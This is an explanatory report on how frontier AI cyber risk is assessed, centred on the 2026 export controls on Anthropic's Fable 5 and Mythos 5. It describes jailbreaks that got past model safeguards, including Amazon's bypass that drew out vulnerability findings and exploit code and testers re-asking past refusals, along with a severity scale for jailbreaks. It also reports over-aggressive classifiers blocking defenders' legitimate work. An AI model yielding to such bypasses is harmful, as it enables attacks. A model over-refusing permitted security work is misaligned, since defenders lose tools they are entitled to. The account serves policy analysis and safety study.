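# Open and scientific risk assessment of frontier AI, and industry's part in federal decisions

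## What an AI risk assessment is and who carries it out

An AI risk assessment is a judgment of how likely an AI model is to cause harm, and how severe that harm would be, given what the model can do, its safeguards and who uses it. Governments and companies assess frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The harms they consider include cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

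Officials often have little time to assess a model's risks. A tester may report that a new model can break into computer networks, and within days officials have to decide whether anyone may use it. The US government was in that position in June 2026, when it put export controls on two models from the developer Anthropic. At that point officials usually have a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do, which is one part of a risk assessment and often the quickest to get.

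### From a capability to a harm

In a July 2026 test, for example, the British and American government testing institutes had Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The model reached step 17 on average and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in its *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

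Kimi K3 can therefore sometimes attack a small, weakly defended network by itself once someone has given it a foothold. How much harm it would do is less clear, because the simulated network had no defenders watching it, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a way in that its builders had included on purpose. A small firm with old software may be much like that network, but a large bank probably isn't.

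An assessor also has to look at safeguards, which are any measures against misuse, such as training a model to refuse, filtering requests or checking who the user is. The assessor must then consider how many people with bad intentions would get the model, and what they could already do without it.

Because of these later links, a less capable model can pose more risk than a more capable one. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps in the same simulated network, more than Kimi K3. But the testers had switched off those models' safeguards to measure the most they could do, and the public versions have safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download it. Kimi K3 could well be the riskier model, but the test can't show whether it is, because the testers did not measure how well the American models' safeguards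 hold up.

Threat modelling means working out the whole path from a model to a harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a structured way of mapping how risks may come about. Some developers make it a condition of their testing. OpenAI, for example, closely tracks a capability only if its staff can identify a causal pathway from it to severe harm. Outsiders have had little say in whether such pathways are right. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores OpenAI 25% for outside validation of its threat models because the company's internal Safety Advisory Group approves them.

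Assessments also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems could not yet carry out cyberattacks autonomously. By July, a model that was about to be released for download had completed a simulated cyberattack on its own.

### Dual use

Cyber capabilities are hard to judge partly because they are dual use, meaning useful for both protection and attack. The clearest example is finding flaws in software. Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a memory corruption flaw, a type of bug that can let an outsider take control of a computer, in a widely used database engine. A defender would use such a finding to write a repair and get people to install it, while an attacker would use it to write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to get in. Because both start by finding the flaw, a request to "look for bugs in this file" doesn't show whether the user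 plans to fix the bugs or exploit them.

The later steps of exploiting a software flaw matter more to attackers than to defenders. ExploitBench, a public benchmark used in the Kimi K3 assessment, measures how far a model gets through these steps, from crashing a program to running any code the attacker likes. Kimi K3 never reached the last step in 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it in 20 on average. But defenders also write exploits to show that a flaw is serious, so a safeguard that blocks everything to do with flaws will block a lot of repair work. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly aggressive safeguards can hamper defenders.

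### Safeguards, and what happens to them when a model is downloadable

Developers usually combine several safeguards. They train the model to refuse harmful requests. They run safety classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block requests or answers judged dangerous. They also monitor use and ban accounts.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past these measures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looks for "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many requests. According to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025), the time AISI needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase, though every system it tested could still be bypassed in some way. Two months later, in February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.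 An assessor therefore learns more from asking how much skill and time it takes to break a safeguard, and whether somebody has since automated the work, than from asking whether anyone can break it.

Open-weight models raise different questions, because anyone can download and run their files and the developer cannot withdraw them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that classifiers, monitoring and bans all depend on the developer controlling access, which a developer gives up by publishing the files. Refusal training stays in the model, but people who have the files can often undo it easily, and sometimes they don't need to. When the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's cyber tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

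AISI also says that open weights let users keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to a task and rely on it not changing, and let researchers do safety work that requires access to the weights.

Open-weight models have weak or no safeguards, so their capability results are a much closer measure of risk. These models also affect how long an assessment of a closed model stays useful. AISI estimated that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Whatever officials decide about a closed model, they may face an open-weight model with similar capabilities and weak or no safeguards within a year. The estimate is based on few models, and AISI does not predict that open-weight developers will match the large jump in cyber capability that it measured in closed models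 in April 2026.

### Who tests and who decides

Developers test their own models before release and report the results in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated safety frameworks, which are plans for managing the risks of more capable models.

Independent evaluators test models that they neither build nor sell. METR, a nonprofit research organisation in California, is best known for measuring how long a task an AI agent can complete by itself. Outside testers often have less access to a model than its developer's staff do, but they can notice things the staff miss.

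The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests leading models before and after release. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, companies use the institute's findings to strengthen their safeguards. The institute also publishes many of its results and tools.

Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST in the Commerce Department. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified tests for national security risks. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI as partners, which NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. ExecutiveGov reported at the time that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations and that developers often supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed.

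The center is now called the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* on its NIST web page. The federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, as Terrill reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026). Most of the center's published work still carries the older name. According to the web page, the center is industry's main point of contact in government and is responsible for guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The center therefore tests American companies' models and also, in part, advocates for those companies.

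The National Security Agency (NSA) is the military's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, its director uses a classified threshold for cyber capability to decide which systems count as covered frontier models. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) quotes the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, as saying "We want access to all the models". It also cites reporting that the NSA uses a version of Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of US military networks.

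The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends civilian federal networks and advises the operators of power, water and other critical systems. CISA, the NSA and the Treasury share the work of building the classified tests. CISA may struggle to do its part because, as the Brennan Center notes, the administration has cut the agency's staff by a third.

The National Cyber Director runs a White House office of a few dozen people that coordinates cyber policy. The office reportedly led much of the drafting of the executive order, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for people considering government work.

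The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department, administers export controls on dual-use goods. Its AI work used to centre on chips and the machines that make them. Since June 2026 it has also helped control access to the models themselves.

The bodies with the most experience of testing models are mostly not the ones that make decisions about them, and their test results may not affect those decisions. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline in June, and that its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision.

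### Three meanings of "transparency"

People who ask for transparency in AI assessment may want testers to publish their results, others to be able to repeat or inspect the tests, or officials to decide by public rules. These are separate demands. A reader needs published results to know what the testers found, inspection to know whether they were right, and public rules to know what follows from the findings. Different people control the results, the tests and the rules, and they have their own reasons for secrecy.

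The results of AI tests often go unpublished. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that earlier agreements gave NIST access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI but did not provide for public transparency about the tests. On June 26, 2026, Senator Ted Budd wrote to two White House officials about press reports that CAISI had been directed to stop publishing its findings. He asked them to allow publication "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

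NIST continued to publish some assessments after that date. Those it lists for particular models cover GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all from Chinese companies. The list includes only a handful of the 40 or more evaluations that CAISI had completed by May. An outsider can therefore learn quite a lot from CAISI about Chinese models that anyone can download, but much less about unreleased American ones.

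Outsiders can check a published score only if they can run the same test on the same model. Anyone with access to Kimi K3 can run ExploitBench and see whether they get the published score of 32%. They can't do this for the American models in the comparison, because the testers used versions without safeguards, which the public can't get. Some of the other tests in CAISI's collection are private, which is reasonable because a model trained on the test questions will score too high.

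One partial substitute is for two institutes to measure the same thing separately. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* also matches it with Opus 4.6. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the two institutes work closely together and may miss the same things.

AISI has released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use, so outsiders can study and reuse a method without seeing what it showed about any particular unreleased model. But methods are often described imprecisely. NIST says that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for validity and reproducibility as only beginning to emerge.

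Executive Order 14409, which is public, has the NSA director designate covered frontier models and specifies whom the director must consult. But the order does not define "covered frontier model", and the benchmark for designation is classified, so a developer can know who will judge its model without knowing the threshold. The law firm Wilson Sonsini expects the process to work as a classified intelligence function.

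A government could also do the opposite by announcing that any model able to finish a certain simulated attack will be released to vetted users first, and then keeping every model's score secret. Developers would know the rule, but outsiders couldn't tell whether officials had followed it.

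## The June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work in a programme called Project Glasswing.

Three days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called them the first known US export controls on a particular frontier model.

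### The Amazon report and the shutdown

Soon after the release, researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Amazon has not published the report. Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, and most of what outsiders know about it comes from her and Anthropic. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris wrote that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. If so, the researchers knew about the flaws in advance, and the report is not evidence that Fable 5 could find flaws nobody knew about.

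Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it on a call with White House officials that had been scheduled to discuss another subject. They suggested taking it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, attribute this account to two people familiar with Amazon, which is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Jassy reportedly told Bessent that the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies, were a concern.

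Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Nobody has named them, and it is unclear what they had seen. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic believed that the government had received one potential jailbreak. Six companies breaking the safeguards separately would be much stronger evidence than one report.

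Accounts of Friday, June 12, conflict too. An official told Axios the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic described a call at 1 p.m. Eastern in which the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. An official also told Fox Business the company had said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said the company's executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

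Anthropic said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. News Times (2026) reported, based on a copy seen by Bloomberg News, that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no basis for the restrictions. He did cite laws that let the government control civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

US export rules treat giving technology to a foreign national as an export even when that person is in the United States (a "deemed export"). The letter's licence requirement therefore covered foreign customers, foreign residents of the US and many of Anthropic's staff. The letter did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off access for everyone.

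### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said publicly that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks also said that the administration had imposed the controls "reluctantly". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had handled the release with a "lack of seriousness", and that the government would never have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. In Axios' *They screwed us*, an official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway.

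Anthropic had said at launch that some jailbreaks were likely. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that perfect resistance is probably impossible for any developer. It planned to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch misuse by monitoring. It added that outside groups and its own staff had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. People close to the company denied that it had ever refused to fix anything.

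In both accounts, Anthropic spent Friday arguing that the finding was minor and did not take the models down before the letter came. The accounts differ mainly on whether officials gave the company enough information to fix anything. Anthropic wrote that the government had provided only verbal evidence. But Amazon had already told Anthropic about the problem, and by Friday evening Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was behind the order. It probably knew roughly what the complaint was, even if officials never explained it fully.

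The two sides also disagree about what happened before the release. Anthropic says the government explicitly approved it. Officials say they had told the company that Fable 5 would be the first test of Executive Order 14409 of June 2, and they say Anthropic failed to "honor" the order. Ortutay (2026) explained in *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions* that the order sets up voluntary government vetting for up to a month before a model's release. Agencies had until August to create the formal process, so Anthropic had no finished procedure to follow in June.

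### Other possible reasons for the order

Amazon's researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also covered Mythos 5, which the public could not use. Officials were already unhappy about who had access to Mythos 5.

Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations due to get an earlier version of Mythos, and the administration approved the list. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of having ties to China, according to Washington Post reporting summarised by Herrera and Nolan. The firm named in other press accounts has denied any such ties. The White House says it threatened export controls at that point, while a source close to Anthropic says the company cut the firm off without needing a threat. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency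 export controls before Fable 5 came out. The Amazon report may therefore have given officials an opportunity to impose controls that some of them already wanted.

Press accounts have also tied the order to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. When the talks failed, the Defense Department declared the company a "supply-chain risk", which bars contractors from using its models in Pentagon work. No US business had received that label before, and Anthropic has challenged it in court.

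A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon fight was completely unrelated to the export controls. The evidence for a link is circumstantial. The dispute had soured relations, and an administration that trusted Anthropic more might have given it longer than an afternoon. The evidence against a link is that the reported terms for the models' return had nothing to do with weapons or surveillance. Anthropic was also not the only developer to face restrictions, since the administration pressed OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners, although it did so through a request rather than an order like the one Anthropic received.

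### The open letter

On Sunday, June 14, a group of security experts led by Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, published an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. More than 40 people had signed it that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, and Ortutay counted more than 100 signatories the next day. They included Moussouris, the computer scientist Paul Vixie, Veracode co-founder Chris Wysopal, Sophos chief executive Joe Levy and the Nvidia security researcher Aaron Grattafiori.

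The signatories' main factual claim was that users could get the capability Amazon had flagged from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older Opus and Sonnet models, and Chinese models such as Kimi 2.7. They described the Mythos models as "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but "not uniquely good". They wrote that Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones, and thought China's government probably had better ones in private. They therefore concluded that the order had taken tools from defenders without reducing the risk.

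Most of the signatories had not read the Amazon report when they signed. Moussouris, who had read it, wrote that colleagues were signing without having seen it. These signatories' experience with other models gives their view some weight, but they had to rely on Moussouris or Anthropic for anything they said about Amazon's specific findings.

"Not uniquely good" is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. Stamos distinguished between the models more carefully in comments to Axios. He said the White House seemed to have been alarmed by Fable 5's ability to write a "proof of concept", which is code that shows a flaw is real and is useful to both attackers and defenders. He said only the Mythos models could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks. The signatories' argument is therefore much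 stronger for Fable 5, as long as its safeguards hold, than for Mythos 5.

The letter went beyond this one case. The signatories asked the government to commit to an "open, scientific and transparent process" for assessing AI risk, and made four demands:

1. Officials should evaluate models scientifically, with input from outside experts.
2. The rules should come from a democratic process.
3. Enforcement should be transparent, and developers should have time to fix a problem before a penalty.
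4. Restrictions should be as small as possible.

Like the letter's signatories, Anthropic accepted some government role in release decisions. It wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Two weeks of talks

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by that Sunday, but the talks had reached an impasse by Tuesday, June 16. According to press accounts, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider currently impossible.

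On June 18, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions and requested answers by June 26 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked which technical evaluations the decision was based on, who had prepared them, whether other public models had the same capability, and whether Commerce had tested all models against the same standard. They also asked whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first, and what it would take to lift the controls.

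On that day Lutnick partly relented. He wrote to Anthropic that "appropriate safeguards" were in place and that Mythos 5 could go to organisations named in an annex, and to the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The annex named over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). About 200 firms had been using Mythos through Glasswing earlier in the month. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

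*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had evaluated "diversion risks", the risks that the technology would reach the wrong people. But neither Axios nor Wingrove and Metz, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026), could establish what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government.

So the version with fewer safeguards came back first. That makes sense if the worry was about who could use the model, since the government could check a hundred organisations but not the general public. Fable 5 took longer. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that on June 27 the Pentagon and the NSA had yet to approve its return, though other agencies had decided it was safe.

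### The retest and the new classifier

During the talks, Anthropic tested whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. It says that many could find the same vulnerabilities, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models it tested, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small models, also reproduced the one exploit that had been demonstrated in code.

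If this is right, the jailbreak gave attackers little beyond what other tools already offered. The result fits what Moussouris had written after reading the report, and contradicts the officials who believed that the jailbreak had unlocked Mythos's full abilities. But the result comes from Anthropic, the company with the most to gain from it, and Anthropic did not publish how many attempts each model needed or how often it failed. The retest also covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, and a model that matches Fable 5 on easy flaws may do much worse than Fable 5 on hard ones.

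Anthropic's description of the findings also changed a little. On June 12 it described a technique used to identify "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It did not mention the exploit demonstration until June 30.

Anthropic considered the finding minor but worked with the government to train a new safety classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It says the model may still give information in a very small fraction of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies to only one technique, so an assessor can infer little from it about how well Fable 5 would resist others.

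When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities and wrote the same demonstration in Anthropic's own retest. If the retest is sound, the classifier probably did little to reduce the risk that Amazon had reported, unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request.

Anthropic says that the classifier flags ordinary users' harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but does not say how much more often. Moussouris warned in June that any attempt at a fix would only make the model worse for defence, and in July complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

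Anthropic also reports that researchers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, tested the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI itself has made no such statement. If Anthropic's account is accurate, Commerce's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when the department imposed the controls. That would fit earlier reporting that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the decision.

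### The terms of the return

Lutnick withdrew the controls in a third letter, dated June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1. His public explanation was a short post on X that gave no findings. He wrote that the department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Webindia123's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The word "approve" is striking because the executive order had made government review voluntary.

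In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the two models, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Baran (2026) adds in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security had updated its evaluation of the diversion risk. The department can restore the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments.

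Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and to assign technical staff to work with the government's testers on those models. It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks and provide computing power for government tests. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

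Officials reportedly first asked for safeguards that nobody could get around. They eventually got a classifier for one known technique and promises about cooperation. Either the government decided the original finding was less serious than it had thought, or it cared more about the cooperation. Its public statements don't make clear which.

### What was never published

- Amazon's report. In mid-June Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it.
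- The names of the other companies that called officials, and any evidence they had.
- The technical basis for the June 12 order, including why Commerce saw a military-intelligence risk in these two models and not in others.
- The evaluations of diversion risk that Commerce relied on when it loosened the controls and again when it lifted them.
- CAISI's results for the old and new safeguards.
- The criteria for lifting the controls, or any answer to the House members' twelve questions.
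- The detailed results of Anthropic's retest, and the rate at which the new classifier blocks harmless requests.

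## Stating the risk and choosing what to compare it with

A risk assessment starts with a written claim about what could go wrong, precise enough that a test could disprove it. The Commerce Department never published such a claim about Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials spoke of a jailbreak and a "national security threat", but neither term is specific enough for a tester to know what to measure.

### Writing a claim that a test can answer

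The claim "This model is dangerous in the wrong hands" is hard to test because no result would count against it. A testable claim specifies the attacker, the task, the model and its safeguards, and the result that would count as dangerous. An assessor might claim that people who can program but have never broken into a network will take over a simulated corporate network in at least 5 of 50 attempts, using the public version of a model with its safeguards on. Fewer than five successes would count against that claim.

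The estimated risk depends heavily on which attacker is assumed. A novice may gain an ability they never had, while a government hacking unit already has people who can break into networks and would mostly save time. If the worry in June was an adversary's military, as the laws cited in Lutnick's letter suggest, the test should have assumed a skilled government team, which gains little from a model that finds publicly catalogued flaws.

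Assessors can also underestimate a risk by counting the wrong thing, such as how many techniques an attacker uses from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques. Anthropic made this count for a state-sponsored spying operation that it disrupted in November 2025, in which the attacker got Claude Code to attempt break-ins around the world with little human help. The attacker had used 30 techniques, about the same number as many medium-risk attackers, but Anthropic's own risk score for the operation was 100 out of 100. The count did not reflect the model's work as an autonomous agent, because the catalogue had no entry for that.

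A longer assessment may need a chain of claims. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues from numbered claims about the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. One is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that the threat modelling is sufficient. The numbering lets critics say exactly which step they reject. But "unlikely" and "low" are judgments, and critics also need to know what evidence would have changed them.

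### Fixing the threshold before the test

Assessors should decide what result would count as dangerous before they see any results. Otherwise, a developer that wants to release a model can usually find reasons to dismiss a high score, and an official who wants to stop the release can argue that even a low score is dangerous. Officials published no criteria for lifting the June controls, so outsiders can't tell whether the models met a standard or officials changed it.

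Developers set their thresholds in safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of these and traces the idea to a 2023 METR proposal. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, describes the usual procedure in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The developer identifies the main risks, sets capability thresholds for them, tests whether a model has reached a threshold, and adds safeguards if the model could enable serious harm without them.

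The words "without them" mean that testers need to measure the model twice, first with the safeguards off to see whether it has crossed the threshold, then with them on to see whether the safeguards hold. A developer that tested only the public version might conclude that a model was harmless when only a breakable filter was preventing harm.

Many thresholds are too vague to settle an argument. OpenAI warned in December 2025 that its new models could pose a "High" cyber risk, including intrusion operations "aimed at real-world effects", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Warns New Models Pose ‘High’ Cybersecurity Risk* (2025). Two honest testers could disagree about whether a given model was close to posing that danger. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticises the frameworks of five large developers because they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds,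 independent audits and clear decision authority. The Frontier Model Forum, which speaks for the developers, also acknowledges that cyber thresholds can be hard to set and evaluate.

Developers also sometimes change their thresholds. Anthropic's August report lists two that it has updated since the previous report, one for AI that automates AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. An update may well be an improvement, and listing it is good practice. A reader should still check whether the developer already had the new model's results when it made the change, and what the verdict would have been under the old wording. Nobody outside government can check this for the NSA's classified threshold.

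### Uplift and the choice of baseline

Uplift, also called marginal risk, is how much more a user can do with a model than with the tools they already have, which are the baseline. One way to measure uplift is a trial in which some people attempt a task with the model and similar people attempt it without the model. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude 4, for example, includes a "bioweapons acquisition uplift trial".

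The choice of baseline can decide whether a model is judged dangerous. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 45 of every 100 novices complete a break-in task with a new model, and that the assessor has decided in advance to call the model dangerous if it adds at least 20 successes per 100 over the baseline.

| Baseline | Successes per 100 with the baseline | Successes per 100 with the new model | Difference | Dangerous? |
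|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 5 | 45 | +40 | Yes |
| Existing hacking tools | 20 | 45 | +25 | Yes |
| Developer's previous model | 30 | 45 | +15 | No |
| Best open-weight model | 35 | 45 | +10 | No |
| Human experts without AI | 80 | 45 | −35 | No |

The model is the same in every row. A search engine baseline shows the assessor how much AI as a whole has added, but few attackers in 2026 would use only a search engine. The developer's previous model is convenient because the developer can run it on the same tasks, but the public may not be able to use it freely. An open-weight model is often the fairest baseline for a determined attacker, who can download it and remove its refusals. Human experts are a sensible baseline only for attackers who could hire them.

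Assessors should also describe the version of the baseline available to an attacker, including its price and safeguards. For example, Anthropic didn't say whether the weaker models in its June retest had their public safeguards on. If the safeguards were off, an ordinary attacker might have got less out of those models than the testers did.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls this the "baselining challenge" and describes it as an open question that might benefit from common practice across the industry. Some developers have already written a baseline into their rules. One company's *Safety Security Framework* (2025) applies certain protections against theft only to models "not inferior to those of at least one open-weight model" on the market, presumably because a thief gains nothing by stealing a model worse than a free one. But almost any model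 is better than some open-weight model, so on a literal reading the exemption would hardly ever apply. The company probably meant the best open-weight model.

### Risk that rises in small steps

If assessors compare each model only with the one before, risk can rise a long way without any model failing the test. In the invented example, suppose the developer's first model raised novices' successes from 5 per 100 to 17, its second to 30, and its third to 45. Each increase is below the threshold of 20, but they total 40.

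Rival developers can make this worse by using each other's models as baselines. Once one company has released a model that finds a certain kind of flaw, its competitors can say that their models add nothing new. Each statement is true, but nobody has assessed the total increase in risk.

One response is to fix the baseline at a particular date. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in 2025, compares the help a model gives with biological and chemical weapons to the help from tools available in 2021. A developer that uses a fixed date can't avoid reaching its threshold by releasing models often.

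A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because after a few years every new model will exceed it, including models that are worse than free ones. Restricting those weaker models would take tools from defenders without taking any from attackers. The open letter made this complaint about the June order.

An assessor can report both baselines because they are useful for different purposes. Comparing with 2021 shows how much the danger has grown and how much governments should spend on preparing for it, while comparing with today's tools shows what restricting one more model would achieve.

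For that second purpose, the baseline should include only what attackers would still have after the restriction. The June order covered only two Anthropic models, so OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was a fair baseline for it. A rule covering every American developer would also restrict GPT-5.5, so officials would have to use foreign and open-weight models as the baseline. Developers who oppose such a rule by pointing to one another's products are using the wrong baseline.

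### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July 2026 Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, a method for turning such comparisons into a score. Anthropic had begun drafting the scale in June with Amazon and other companies so that developers and governments could discuss a new finding in the same terms. Assessors use it to score a single jailbreak, not a whole model, on four axes.

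| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attackers get nothing beyond the tools they already have (0) | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences (4) |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability (0) | It works on many targets, tasks or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt is enough, or the first or second try works |
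| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret (0) | It is public or very easy to find |

Capability gain, or uplift, is how much more attackers can do with the model than with what they can already get, such as scanners, public exploit collections and other widely available models. Poor output lowers the score for capability gain. For example, if a jailbroken model reports a hundred flaws and most are false, the attacker still needs an expert to sort them.

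Ease of weaponization is about skill with language models, while capability gain is about skill in hacking. A jailbreak that takes a brilliant prompter weeks to get working would score low on ease, but it would score high on gain if it produced something that would impress the best hackers.

Assessors add the four scores, and the total determines the level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, however, assessors stop scoring and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, no matter how easy or well known it is.

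*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, an old way of inserting commands into a website's database, gets CJS-0 because common tutorials already teach it.

Assessors may raise the calculated level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons for raising it: the jailbreak has already produced something very dangerous, nobody can fix it soon, or it becomes much worse when combined with other known jailbreaks.

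Anthropic doesn't explain why the adjustment can only raise the total, but the rule makes sense when developers grade findings about their own products, because a company that dislikes a result can't lower the total after adding up the scores. It can still give low scores to begin with, and the zero rule makes capability gain the obvious place to do that.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

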